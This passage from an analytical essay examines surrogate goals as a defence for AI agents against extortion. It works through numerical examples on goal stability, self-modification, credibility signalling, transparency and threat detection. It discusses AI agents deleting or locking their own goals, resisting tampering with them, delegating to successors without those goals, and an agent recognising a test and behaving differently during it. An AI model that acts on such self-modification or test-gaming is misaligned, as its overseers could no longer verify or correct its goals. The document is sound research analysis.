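Errors could also build up. If each new goal has to weigh 1% more than the previous one to attract threats, the weight doubles after about 70 steps, which makes the firm much easier to extort. A rival that missed the latest announcement might also threaten an earlier goal. That wouldn't harm the firm, but it would leave the agent with several goals to defend.

An endless series of added goals requires agents that are either short-sighted or unable to bind their successors. An agent that looks ahead can see that its successor will add another goal, and so on. The later goals do nothing for it and use up resources it cares about. It would prefer to add one more goal and prevent any further changes, or to add none if it cannot prevent them. But if an agent can bind its successor, a principal may be able to bind the first agent too and prevent the series from starting.

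### Giving the agent a reason to keep the goal

Baumann disagrees with Yudkowsky that the instability is insurmountable. He suggests that the agent could care intrinsically about keeping its modified utility function. In Yudkowsky's notation, the designer adds another term, R, under which any change to V, W or R itself is a loss.

W was unstable because an agent may be able to prevent violations of W by deleting it. R does not have this weakness, because deleting R violates R. When the agent considers a successor without R, it still evaluates the change by its present goals and therefore sees it as bad.

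For this to work, R has to outweigh whatever the agent would gain from changing its goals. With ten threats to come, adding a new surrogate goal would cost the agent $10 and save it $600, so R has to be worth more than $590 to it. If the surrogate goal had a weight of 3,000, deleting it would save the agent $5,400, and R would have to be even larger. R must also cover successors and any other agents the agent builds to act for it. Otherwise, the agent could keep its own goals intact and delegate to an agent without W.

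The agent also cares about R, which gives extortionists another target. A rival could threaten to tamper with the agent's goals unless the agent leaves the market. This would be a bad trade for the principal, because tampering could damage V as well as W. An agent with ordinary goals already has reason to resist tampering, but R would make the agent give up more to prevent it.

The alternative is to make changes impossible instead of undesirable. Oesterheld said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI, because designers can give it any goals and change its source code. But a commitment made this way may not last, because whoever can change the code once may be able to change it again.

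Baumann admits that it is unclear how to implement such a commitment, and he credits Johannes Treutlein, who commented on a draft, with a further objection. The agent may later discover a good reason to change its utility function that is unrelated to avoiding threats. If its designer has made the change impossible, the agent will have to keep the old one.

A surrogate goal is itself likely to need changes. Suppose a central bank begins to replace burned banknotes for a small fee. Threatening to burn money now costs the rival almost nothing, so the rival makes thirty such threats over the agent's lifetime instead of ten. An agent locked into the surrogate goal still concedes to four in five of them, and the firm loses $4,800. If the agent could delete the goal, the firm would face the original ten threats to run advertisements and lose $2,200.

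If the bank doesn't change its policy, the firm loses $1,600 with the lock. Suppose that without the lock the agent would certainly delete the goal, and the firm would lose $2,200. The lock then saves the firm $600 if the policy stays the same and costs it $2,600 if the policy changes. It is worth having only if the firm thinks a change is less than about 19% likely.

The firm could keep the power to approve changes to the goal, just as a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The firm could then repair the goal when the bank changed its policy. But it would also be tempted to remove the goal whenever a rival threatened to burn money, since the burning would not hurt the firm itself. A rival that expected this would threaten to run advertisements instead. The firm could require a long delay between approving a change and making it, so that it could respond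 to new banking rules but not escape a threat already made.

Baumann's dormant surrogate goal, which becomes active only when the agent detects a threat, may need less protection against deletion. He notes that an agent still following its initial goals, V, seems to have no incentive to remove the trigger, because the trigger protects V. Once a rival threatens to burn money, the agent wants to prevent the burning, so it wouldn't gain from deleting the surrogate goal. Its successor wouldn't care about the burning and would refuse the rival's demand, and the rival would burn the money. This argument relies on the agent detecting threats correctly and returning to its initial goals after each one. If the surrogate goal stayed active, the agent could delete it before the next threat or protect it with another surrogate goal.

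### Agents that follow the policy that was best in advance

Baumann also argues that some agents would not need to modify themselves. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* chooses the best policy, which assigns an action to every possible input, before it knows which situation it will face. It then follows that policy even if another action would be better once it knows. If the best policy for achieving V is to treat certain threats as though W mattered, the agent will do so while caring only about V.

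In the advertising dispute, an updateless agent could compare two policies. If it ignores threats to burn money, the rival threatens advertisements and the firm loses an average of $220 per threat. If it treats threats to burn money like threats of advertisements, the rival can threaten to burn money instead and the firm loses $160, so the agent chooses this second policy. When the rival threatens to burn $100, the agent may then give up $200 to prevent something it doesn't mind, because its policy of giving in to such threats keeps the rival from threatening advertisements.

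Such an agent has no surrogate goal to delete or to protect with another. It also has no reason to campaign against people who burn banknotes as a protest. The closest it could come to deletion would be abandoning the policy, and if the rival could foresee this, it would go back to threatening to run advertisements.

The reply assumes that responding to surrogate threats is the best policy and that the agent sticks to it under pressure. An updateless agent might do better by refusing every threat, if threateners could predict this and would give up, and it would then have no use for a surrogate goal. Once a threat is made, conceding costs $200 and refusing costs nothing, so an agent that reconsidered its policy would refuse.

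DiGiovanni leaves open whether updateless decision theory removes the need for commitments in the usual sense, but treats resolving to follow the theory as a commitment in itself. On that view, a principal who relies on the theory still has to make sure the agent won't abandon it, just as one who relies on a surrogate goal has to make sure the agent won't delete it. If the agent abandons the theory, the firm faces threats of advertisements again, but until then the agent has no extra goal to spend the firm's money on.

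## The cost of making a surrogate goal believable

Two of Baumann's requirements, credibility and non-interference, conflict because a rival learns what an agent cares about mostly by watching what it does. For example, repeated precautions against death are strong evidence that an agent wants to survive. If an agent devotes no resources to its surrogate goal, it gives no sign of having one, so threateners doubt the surrogate and threaten its original goal instead.

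Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent really minds burned money. If the agent behaves as it would without the goal until someone threatens it, the rival sees nothing beforehand that could raise this estimate. Inactivity even lowers the estimate if the rival expects a sincere agent to protect its goal. For example, suppose an agent with the goal has a 90% chance of visibly spending money on it in any given year, and an agent without the goal has a 10% chance. A single year without spending then lowers the rival's estimate from 30% to about 5%.

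People show some of what they care about without meaning to, for example by getting angry. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a 2019 research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, points out that AI systems have no such evolved signals. The foundation also thinks outsiders probably won't find these systems' goals easy to identify, so the systems will have to signal them through their actions.

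Baumann suggests that an agent might spend some resources on its surrogate goal to make the goal credible. This spending would help the principal, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how easily an agent that only pretends to have the goal could spend the same amount.

### When spending works as a signal

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an observer can learn something from a costly action. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not raise productivity, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − *y\** < 1, and the more productive ones get *y\** units if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is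 between 1 and 2. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would get it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing.

When agents spend their own resources, protecting a surrogate goal meets Spence's condition that a signal must cost honest senders less than pretenders. An agent that cares about burned money values preventing the burning itself, while a pretender benefits only if the rival believes it cares. But if a firm pays for its agent's spending, each dollar costs the firm the same whether or not the agent is sincere. An honest firm can then distinguish itself from a pretender only if it gains more from being believed.

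Baumann considers whether an agent might do better by claiming a surrogate goal it doesn't have, but notes that the threatener may see through the claim. In the advertising dispute, a firm with a real surrogate goal saves $60 of the $220 it would otherwise lose on average per threat. A firm that only pretends to have the goal can refuse every threat to burn money, and it saves the full $220 for as long as its rival believes the claim.

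Suppose the rival stops believing in the goal after two refusals in a row and goes back to threatening advertisements. A pretender that always refuses saves $440 before this happens. A sincere firm refuses one threat in five, so it will sometimes refuse twice in a row by chance and lose the rival's trust. Even with that risk, it can expect to save about $530 over ten threats. It can therefore visibly spend a little over $440 protecting money from fire before the first threat and still come out ahead, but a pretender that did the same would lose money. With eight threats or fewer, the sincere firm expects to save less than $440, so a pretender would be willing to outspend it.

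This signal uses up more than four fifths of the surrogate goal's benefit. It also costs far more than the agent would spend for its own reasons, which was about $41 in the earlier spending model even when the chance of a burning was one half. The signal uses up a smaller share of the benefit when threats are more destructive. If the advertisements would do $3,000 of damage and the agent still refused one threat in five, the honest firm would save about $5,300 over ten threats and the pretender would save $1,520 over two. Spending a little over $1,520 on the signal would then use up less than a third of the honest firm's benefit.

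A subtler pretender could defeat the signal by refusing every other threat, so that it never refused twice in a row. It would save $1,200 over the ten threats, more than the honest firm does, so no amount of spending would set the honest firm apart from it. The rival would have to keep a longer record of refusals, and a pretender that conceded often enough to pass that test would no longer cheat the rival of much.

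*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. *Sinking costs* means spending in advance, as when a state's leaders pay to mobilise troops, while *tying hands* costs leaders something only if they fail to follow through. A firm could tie its hands by depositing money that it forfeits if an auditor finds that its agent lacks the surrogate goal. An honest firm gets the deposit back, so the deposit can be large enough to deter any pretender. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) adds instalment costs and reducible costs. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. The deposit looks much better value than fireproofing banknotes, but it requires an auditor who can tell whether the agent has the surrogate goal.

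### Letting the threatener see the goal

If outsiders could check an agent's goals directly, the agent would not have to waste resources to prove them. Baumann hopes developers will build advanced AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone.

A surrogate goal is easier to make believable if the agent has it from the start. Baumann points out that an agent that already has the goal would rather keep it secret, so it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. A developer has no such motive for secrecy and can publish the agent's instructions before deploying it. Rivals still have to trust that the developer deployed the agent it described and that the instructions worked. Oesterheld and colleagues show that getting the instructions to work is difficult with language models. The models they only prompted to adopt a surrogate goal matched their usual responses to threats much less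 closely than the models they fine-tuned (trained further on examples). A rival could read a prompt, which is plain text, but fine-tuning changes a model's numerical weights, which a rival cannot read like a set of instructions.

An agent's ability to change its own goals can also make it harder to trust. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI system that visibly changes its utility function so that it would lose utility by breaking its word, which lets others believe its promises. But the same ability gives them less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation, since it could break a promise and then modify itself again to win back later partners. A visible surrogate goal therefore also needs a visible lock against further changes, and that lock brings its own risks.

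Inspecting the agent's code or weights would be more direct. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, write that a principal who gives its representative an altered utility function needs a high degree of transparency into how the representative makes decisions. They think this is sometimes achievable, but not when people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their minds. Even complete source code may leave what the Effective Altruism Foundation calls a credibility gap. In its example, two robots choose by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program but can't be sure the other robot will press the button its program selects.

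Outsiders have much less access than this to most current agents. Oesterheld and colleagues could not obtain the output probabilities of most leading closed-weight models, let alone examine how those models reached a decision. DiGiovanni mentions that future AI systems might use subagents with auditable instructions, and raises the research question of whether a surrogate goal would work because counterparts "could simply verify the goal modification". Neither work demonstrates a method for verifying it.

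Full transparency might also reveal too much. A rival that can read everything learns that the firm's agent concedes when it thinks a threat is more than two thirds likely to be real, and can adjust its demands accordingly. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The agent could prove that it has the surrogate goal without showing how it will respond to a particular threat.

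Baumann's other suggestion is faithful simulation. A threatener that could run an accurate copy of the target would see how the target responds to surrogate threats. A limited version of this is already possible. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with a default threat and an equally costly surrogate threat, and repeatedly sampled how language models responded. A rival with access to the same model and prompt could do the same. If the agent concedes four times in five and the rival takes 36 samples per scenario, the standard error is almost 7 percentage points for the rate in a single scenario, but less than 1 point for the average rate across all 101.

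These experiments tested only the target's responses, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. A rival would have to worry that the firm had supplied one agent for testing and deployed another, or that the agent recognised the test and conceded only during it.

Contracts are the most familiar way to make a promise credible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that courts or the risk to a party's reputation can enforce a promise if outsiders can check afterwards whether the party kept it. Their later work extends such promises to payments between the parties and insurance-like contracts with outsiders. But a goal is hard to put in a contract. When an agent refuses to give in to a threat to burn money, a court cannot easily tell whether the agent lacked the surrogate goal or had it and thought the rival was bluffing. The contract would therefore have to specify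 the agent's actions rather than its goals.

### Why the surrogate threat has to be a better deal

Even a rival that fully believes in the surrogate goal has no reason to threaten it instead of the original goal if both threats cost the same and get the same response. The Effective Altruism Foundation proposes making the surrogate goal slightly cheaper to threaten. If burning $99 affects the agent as much as $100 of advertisements, the rival does at least as well in every case by threatening to burn the money, and better when it has to follow through.

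A rival that doubts the surrogate goal may need a larger discount to threaten it. DiGiovanni defines the discount as the cost of carrying out a default threat divided by the cost of carrying out a surrogate threat that the agent takes equally seriously. This ratio need only be slightly above 1 if the rival is certain that the agent has the goal, but it may have to be higher if the rival needs compensation for the risk of threatening something the agent doesn't care about.

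The required discount can grow quickly. In the advertising dispute, the rival earns an average of $100 from each default threat. Suppose a sincere agent concedes to four out of five surrogate threats, however little the rival has to burn, while a pretender refuses them all. Suppose also that the rival always follows through.

| Rival's confidence that the goal is real | Most the burning can cost if the rival is to switch | Cost ratio |
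|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | 1.0 |
| 99% | $90 | 1.1 |
| 95% | $58 | 1.7 |
| 90% | $29 | 3.5 |
| Below 83% | No amount is low enough | None |

If the rival is less than five-sixths confident that the goal is real, it would do better to threaten advertisements even if burning money cost it nothing. At 95% confidence, the discount works, but the rival now earns about $108 from each threat if the goal is real. This gives it more reason to make threats, so the firm may face more of them. Evidence that raised the rival's confidence to 99% would lower those earnings to about $102, so a firm that pays for credibility gets some of the money back because the rival has less incentive to extort it.

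### When only the threatener knows its costs

A rival may also prefer one threat for reasons the target cannot see. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this as a two-stage game. The target first decides whether to concede an amount *R*. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out a threat that lowers the target's payoff by *T* and its own by *C*. When both sides know that *C* is positive, the threatener has no reason to carry out the threat, so the target refuses and no harm is done.

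Baumann then replaces −C with θ, the threatener's payoff from following through, which only the threatener knows. θ might be positive if, for example, the threatener wants a reputation for toughness. The threatener follows through when θ is at least zero, and the target concedes when R < P(θ ≥ 0)·T. If the demand is 20 and the harm is 100, the target concedes when it thinks the threatener is more than 20% likely to follow through. At lower probabilities it refuses, and the threatener sometimes carries out the threat.

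With a surrogate goal, the threatener has two private payoffs, θ_O for carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ_S for the surrogate. Baumann assumes that the threatener fully believes in the surrogate goal, so it threatens whichever goal gives it the higher payoff. If *p* is the probability that it carries out the threat, the surrogate goal saves the principal an average of

p·T·P(θ_S > θ_O).

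The saving comes with a loss in bargaining. To estimate it, Baumann supposes that the two sides negotiate over *R*, and that if they fail to agree, the target gets −αT and the threatener gets −αC. Here α is between 0 and 1 and measures how credible the threat is. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with no agreement, which in this case is (αT − R)(αC + R). Setting the derivative with respect to *R* to zero gives

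R = α(T − C)/2.

The target therefore concedes more when the threatener loses less by carrying out the threat. With *T* at 100 and α at 0.5, lowering *C* from 20 to 16 raises the concession from 20 to 21. The target concedes an extra α(θ_S − θ_O)/2 whenever the threatener switches to the surrogate goal, and nothing extra otherwise.

The saving and the loss both arise only when a threat moves to the surrogate goal. Subtracting one from the other gives a net benefit of

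P(θ_S > θ_O) × (pT − αm/2),

where *m* is the average advantage of the surrogate threat among the threateners that switch. The surrogate goal is worth having if the harm it avoids per deflected threat is greater than the extra concession.

In Baumann's example, the payoffs from the original threat and the surrogate threat are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean payoff is 0 for the original threat and μ for the surrogate threat. The target can raise μ by making the surrogate goal easier to threaten. Baumann plots the general shape of the gain and the loss. The table gives the results of his formulas with α = 0.5, for an expected harm *pT* of 1 (such as a 1% chance of losing 100) and of 10.

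| Average advantage of the surrogate threat, μ | Threats deflected | Bargaining loss | Net benefit if pT = 1 | Net benefit if pT = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.36 | 4.86 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.51 | 0.41 | 8.70 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.75 | 0.23 | 9.08 |

A surrogate goal that is no easier to threaten on average than the original goal deflects only half the threats. It still weakens the target's position, because each threatener can choose whichever goal suits it better. Making the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten deflects more threats but weakens the target's position further. The best value of μ is about 1.2 when the expected harm is 1 and about 3.1 when it is 10, so a target facing worse threats should offer a larger inducement.

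Baumann concludes that a target cannot make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still be likely to deflect threats, and that for some values of *T*, *p* and α no surrogate goal may be worthwhile. The second conclusion is almost true with normal distributions. If *pT* were only 0.1, the only surrogate goals with a positive net benefit would be so unattractive to threaten that they deflected at most about one threat in a thousand, and using even a tiny amount of resources to maintain them would wipe out the gain. Baumann thinks a surrogate goal could still be worth the concessions when *T* is very large.

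Assuming that the payoffs are independent may overstate the problem for burning money. A rival loses the same amount of cash whether it burns $100 or spends it on advertisements, and the two actions differ only in matters such as reputation and third parties' reactions. If the two payoffs had a correlation of 0.9, the target could deflect 92% of threats with a μ of 0.63 instead of 2, and its bargaining loss would fall from 0.51 to 0.16. Baumann also calls his choice of disagreement point debatable, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

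### When neither side is sure how vulnerable the goal is

*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener that has no private information and is unsure how vulnerable each goal is to threats. Vulnerability includes how much the target cares about the goal, the resources needed to carry out the threat, and whether third parties would punish it. Both sides know how uncertain the threatener is. The threatener targets the surrogate goal only if E[U(X_s)] > E[U(X_i)], where X_s and X_i are its estimates of the vulnerability of the surrogate and initial goals, and U(x) is its utility from threatening a goal with vulnerability *x*.

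If the threatener's utility U is linear in the target's vulnerability, the surrogate goal only has to be slightly more vulnerable on average than the original for the threatener to target it. If U has diminishing returns, the threatener prefers the goal it knows more about, because a very vulnerable target is worth little more to it than a moderately vulnerable one, while threatening an invulnerable target wastes effort. The better-known goal will usually be the original one. For example, a threatener can be confident that a firm minds losing customers.

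Baumann considers cases where the estimates are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The table, calculated from his conditions, is for the case where the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly. It shows how many times more vulnerable the surrogate has to be on average before the threatener switches to it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the surrogate's estimated vulnerability.

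| Threatener's utility | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U(x) = x | 1 | 1 |
| U(x) = x^0.1 | 1.6 | 6 |
| U(x) = 1 − 1/x | 2.7 | 55 |

In the last row, the threatener suffers badly if the target turns out to be nearly invulnerable. A target that had to make itself 55 times more vulnerable would give up far more in bargaining than most surrogate goals could save. Baumann doesn't claim that real threateners have such utilities, and he leaves out how much the target would mind the extra vulnerability.

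He also suspects that a target can raise the average estimate more easily than it can reduce the uncertainty, which would make the concessions larger. Credible evidence about the goal would help reduce that uncertainty. If a firm let its rival test the agent thoroughly enough to cut σ from 2 to 1, the required increase in vulnerability in the last row would fall from a factor of 55 to a factor of 2.7.

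## Choosing a surrogate goal that needs little protection

A principal can remove some of its agent's reasons to protect a surrogate goal by choosing the goal carefully. Accidents and pranks are the easiest to deal with. Threats are harder, because a surrogate goal deflects threats only if someone can profitably threaten it, so the principal can't rule them out entirely.

### Rarity

An agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent Baumann's platinum sphere from existing doesn't need to spend resources guarding against someone making one by accident. Baumann suggests making the object even rarer by specifying a temperature or a complicated, irregular shape, but this saves nothing more once accidents are already too unlikely to be worth guarding against.

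An extortionist can still order a sphere of any size, so the agent has the same reasons to guard against threats. If the specified diameter is too exact, a sphere that comes out a tenth of a millimetre too wide won't matter to the agent, and an extortionist worried about such errors may threaten the agent's life instead. Specifying a narrow range of diameters would avoid this problem, and spheres in that range would be almost as rare.

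A rare object may also stop being rare once an agent announces its aversion to it. Announcing an aversion to 42.82 cm spheres gives anyone who dislikes the agent or wants to see what happens a reason to cast one, which nobody had before.

### The cost of a violation

Pranks are much more likely if a violation is cheap. Suppose 1,000 people read about a firm's surrogate goal, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of violating it as a joke if doing so is free. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the firm's agent treats a violation as equivalent to losing $300, and each dollar spent on protection removes about 1% of the remaining risk, the agent spends about $64 on protection. If a violation instead costs $100, and each reader has only a one-in-100,000 chance of paying that much for a joke, the chance of a violation falls to about 1% and the agent spends nothing on protection.

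Baumann suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might be a kind of surrogate goal, standing in for the success of a country or religion, though he calls this debatable. If they are, they show the problem with surrogate goals that are easy to violate. A flag costs a few dollars, people burn flags to provoke others, and some countries use police and courts to stop them.

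Baumann's sphere would weigh about 880 kilograms and contain tens of millions of dollars' worth of platinum, so most pranksters couldn't afford to make it. But whoever makes the sphere can melt it down and sell the metal afterwards. A rich extortionist could therefore carry out the threat for a small fraction of the platinum's price, whereas a rival that burns its own money loses all of it.

The designer can discourage violations by making them more expensive, but only while they cost the rival less than the default threat. If the rival had to burn $150 to upset the agent as much as $100 of advertisements would, fewer people would burn money as a joke, but the rival would go back to threatening advertisements. The cost of the default threat is also reduced by whatever the rival gains from carrying it out. If the advertisements would win the rival $40 of new business, their net cost would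 be only $60, so the agent would have to mind the burning of slightly less than $60 as much as it minds the whole campaign.

Some threats also change what the target can do next, and Baumann considers this effect very hard to reproduce with a surrogate goal. A punch in the face may knock a person out and end the fight, but a light tap on the chest can't, however much the person claims to hate it.

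The resources needed to carry out a threat differ between threateners and change over time, so Baumann proposes a "surrogate goal function", a rule that selects a surrogate goal for each set of circumstances to keep threats equally attractive. Violating the surrogate goal would then take as many resources as carrying out the default threat, but the agent would still have to guard against threats.

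### Scale

An extortionist who wants a large concession may threaten everything the target cares about at once. Baumann points out that caring more about the surrogate goal than the original isn't enough to prevent this. He suggests a surrogate goal such as preventing the creation of a sphere, where the outcome gets worse without limit as the sphere gets bigger. An extortionist who wants to make the threat worse would then threaten to create a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

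Suppose the rival in the advertising dispute wants the firm to give up $1,000. If the agent counts a loss of 300 no matter how much money the rival burns, it will never pay $1,000 to prevent the burning, and the rival will threaten advertisements as well. If the agent counts a loss of 3 for every dollar burned, the rival can threaten to burn $400, which the agent counts as a loss of 1,200. The agent then concedes if it thinks there is a more than five-sixths chance that the rival will follow through.

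When large and small threats both target the surrogate goal, the agent has less need for separate defences of the original goal. But it will spend more on protecting the surrogate when the stakes are high. If protection is as effective as before, the agent would spend about $179 to guard against a 50% chance of a $400 burning, compared with $41 for a $100 burning.

The harm from the surrogate threat should also grow at the same rate as the harm from the default threat. Suppose the first $100 of advertisements does $300 of damage, but the second $100 adds only $150 because most customers have already seen them. An agent that treats every dollar burned as a $3 loss would count burning $200 as a $600 loss, while $200 of advertisements would do only $450 of damage. Large surrogate threats would then be too powerful, and the rival would make more of them.

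Making a surrogate goal scale with size can conflict with keeping its object rare. If the agent considers every platinum sphere bad in proportion to its size, it has a reason to object to platinum beads. The designer could avoid this by counting only spheres at least 42.82 cm across and treating larger ones as worse.

Capping the agent's utility function would limit how much it spends. Baumann mentions AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's proposal to reduce the size of threats by cutting off the function at a certain level. If the cap applied only to the surrogate goal, extortionists would also threaten the original goal whenever they wanted more than the cap allowed. If it applied to both goals, the agent would stop distinguishing between very bad outcomes and even worse ones.

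### Weight

Yudkowsky considers giving an AI a reason to keep its surrogate goal by choosing a goal of preventing some kind of event that people don't otherwise care about, but that would probably happen at least once without any threat. Since the AI would then have events to prevent even without threats, he would give the surrogate goal a low enough weight that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent them and doesn't neglect its original goal.

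That weight may be far too low to attract threats. Suppose the surrogate event has a 50% chance of happening, protection has an effectiveness *k* of 0.5, and the designer wants the AI to spend at most 5 units on it. In both versions of the earlier spending model, the weight can be at most about 49. If the AI gives a weight of 1,000,000 to the disaster that extortionists would otherwise threaten, it will concede about 20,000 times less to prevent the surrogate event than to prevent the disaster, so extortionists will keep threatening the disaster.

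Raising the weight of the surrogate event to 1,000,000 would attract the threats. The AI would then spend about 25 units on prevention if each unit removed the same share of the remaining risk, and about 1,000 if each further unit removed a smaller share. Baumann's models of private information and uncertainty showed that designers may have to set the weight even higher to deflect threats.

A low weight also keeps a surrogate goal from serving Yudkowsky's other purpose, which was to protect against an error that reverses the AI's goals. An AI that sought the worst outcome by its old standards would have little reason to cause an event with a weight of 49 if it could cause a disaster with a weight of 1,000,000.

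The conflict is smaller if natural violations are much easier to prevent than deliberate ones. A sprinkler system protects stored cash from accidental fires, but it doesn't stop a rival from taking its own banknotes outside and lighting them. If each unit of spending removed more than 99% of the remaining risk of accidental fires, an agent that gave the burning of banknotes a weight of 1,000,000 would need to spend only about 3 units on preventing them. It would still spend more to stop deliberate burnings.

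The designer can also leave most natural violations out of the goal. For one of their methods, Oesterheld and colleagues instruct the model to look only for threats to burn banknotes that belong to the threatener. Wasteful spending, burning other valuables and burning somebody else's money don't count. An agent with this goal has no reason to install sprinklers in other people's houses. The wording matters because some of the models they tested took "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it. An agent that made this mistake and held the goal all the time would have a reason to interfere with almost any bad purchase.

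### Dormancy

A dormant surrogate goal can have a high weight during a threat and no weight at other times. Baumann describes it as a trigger that changes the agent's goals and, less formally, as a dislike of platinum spheres only when they are made as the result of a threat.

Both versions remove the agent's reason to prevent accidents. But an agent with a permanent dislike of threat-related spheres has a reason to lobby against extortionists now, because it already minds the spheres they may make next year, while an agent with a trigger doesn't mind any sphere until a threat arrives.

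The agent with a trigger still has a reason to avoid threats, because it knows it will concede to many of them. In the advertising dispute, it would pay up to $160 to prevent a threat, the same as the firm would, while an agent whose goal is always active would pay up to $220.

Once the trigger has fired, the agent may spend money that its principal would rather keep. Suppose the agent thinks the rival is 60% likely to burn its own $100 if the agent refuses. The agent expects to lose 180 by refusing and 200 by conceding, so it refuses. If each dollar of legal fees removes about 1% of the remaining risk, the agent then spends $59 on lawyers to try to prevent the burning.

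The deadline limits this spending, since a threat that expires in a week leaves no time to lobby for a new law. The designer can limit it further by making the goal cover only the burning named in the current threat and switching the goal off when the threat ends.

Dormancy would matter even more in Baumann's variant where the surrogate outcome is something the principal would like. For example, the rival could threaten to give $100 to a hospital that the firm's owners support, and the hospital would get the money if the agent refused the rival's demand. But an agent whose surrogate goal was always active would try to stop people from donating to the hospital, so the principal would pay for the campaign and also lose the donations. Baumann thinks a dormant goal might solve this, though he considers the variant particularly brittle.

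He also considers an *indirect surrogate goal*, under which the agent cares about whichever surrogate goal it would choose if it could work out all the details. Until somebody works them out, the agent has nothing to protect, but extortionists may go back to threatening the original goal because they don't know what else to threaten.

### Telling threats from trades

A trigger has to distinguish threats from trades that benefit both sides, which Baumann calls quite difficult. The difference often depends on something the agent can't observe. Suppose an employee says she will join a competitor unless she gets a raise. If the competitor has offered her a better job, she is telling her employer about her best alternative, and paying her more is an ordinary trade. If she would hate to leave and talks about leaving only to get the raise, she is making a threat.

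The default instructions that Oesterheld and colleagues give their models include a similar case. An employee asks for a reasonable raise and says he will otherwise take his insider knowledge to a competitor. The instructions list this as an effective threat, along with a business that demands a 15% discount and says it will otherwise open a competing store. But the employee might want the other job anyway, and the store might be profitable.

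A trigger that responds only to surrogate threats is easier to get right, because people rarely threaten to burn their own banknotes during an ordinary sale. The rival also wants the agent to recognise the threat, because the agent won't concede to a threat it doesn't recognise. The two sides could even agree on fixed wording for it.

Mistakes in recognizing threats would still harm the firm. If the agent misses a surrogate threat, its surrogate goal stays dormant and it refuses. The rival burns the money, and the firm loses nothing on that occasion. But a rival that expects the agent to miss some threats has less reason to make surrogate threats, just as it would if it doubted that the goal was real. The firm then has to let the rival achieve the same effect by burning less money. A false alarm activates the goal when nobody is making a threat, and the agent may call in lawyers or abandon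 a good deal.

Suppose the firm's agent takes part in 10,000 ordinary negotiations and faces ten threats a year. Each false alarm costs $20. The agent concedes to four in five threats it detects. The firm sets the amount to be burned just low enough for the rival to switch, if such an amount exists. The table compares three invented detectors.

| False alarms in ordinary negotiations | Threats missed | Most the burning can cost | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly saving on threats | Net benefit |
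|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $90 | $2,000 | $616 | −$1,384 |
| 0.1% | 5% | $58 | $200 | $680 | +$480 |
| 0.01% | 20% | No amount is low enough | $20 | 0 | −$20 |

The first detector is right 99% of the time, but it loses money because ordinary negotiations outnumber threats by a thousand to one, which makes about ten out of eleven of its alarms false. The third detector gives almost no false alarms, but it misses so many threats that the rival does better by threatening advertisements.

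The second detector saves the firm slightly more per threat than the first because the firm doesn't concede to threats that its agent misses. But missing threats isn't necessarily good for the firm, because the saving lasts only while the rival keeps making surrogate threats. At a miss rate of 5%, the rival will make them only if the burning costs $58 or less.

### When several agents have surrogate goals

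An agent's surrogate goal also affects others who share its original goal. In Baumann's example of the relatives, suppose Alice and three relatives would each pay $100 to save her life, so an extortionist who threatens to kill her can collect $400. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, and Alice's is to prevent the creation of a platinum sphere, an extortionist who threatens to make the sphere can collect only $100, because her relatives don't mind it, and so will prefer to threaten her life.

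If all four adopt the same sphere, the threat to make it is worth $400 again. Suppose a neighbour, Bob, has chosen the same sphere to deflect threats against his own life. He will also pay $100 to prevent it, although he wouldn't have paid to save Alice. The extortionist now collects $500, and Bob pays to stop a threat that would otherwise have targeted Alice's family.

Baumann's solution is an *isometric mapping*, which assigns a surrogate goal to each original goal and preserves the distances between goals, so two people's surrogate goals are as similar as their original goals. A simple version might use banknotes with names written on them. Alice's relatives would mind the burning of notes with her name as much as her death, while Bob would mind only the burning of notes with his name.

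Everyone would have to follow the same system, but Baumann expects that some agents may have an incentive not to. A relative who secretly ignored notes with Alice's name on them would save $100 whenever an extortionist threatened to burn the notes. But the threat would then be worth only $300, and extortionists who noticed would go back to threatening Alice's life.

Sharing a surrogate goal can also increase the total spent on protecting it. Suppose each of the four counts a violation as a $100 loss, the probability of a violation is 50%, and each dollar of protection removes about 1% of the remaining risk. None of them would pay for protection alone, because the first dollar would save the buyer only 50 cents. But that dollar would save the four of them $2 in total, so together they would agree to spend about $69. Pooling money like this makes sense for a fire brigade, but if the four are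 acting for principals who don't care about the sphere, the principals are paying for protection they don't want.

On the other hand, threateners are more likely to believe in a surrogate goal that many agents share, because people often judge what someone cares about from what people in general care about. Baumann points out that an attacker expects a punch in the face to work because everyone dislikes being punched, and doesn't need to study the victim. If someone claimed to mind a tap on the chest more than a punch, the attacker would probably still punch them. A large part of the population would have to adopt the new goal before attackers changed their behaviour, and Baumann thinks this may partly explain why surrogate goals are rare among people.

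## Changing only how the agent responds to threats

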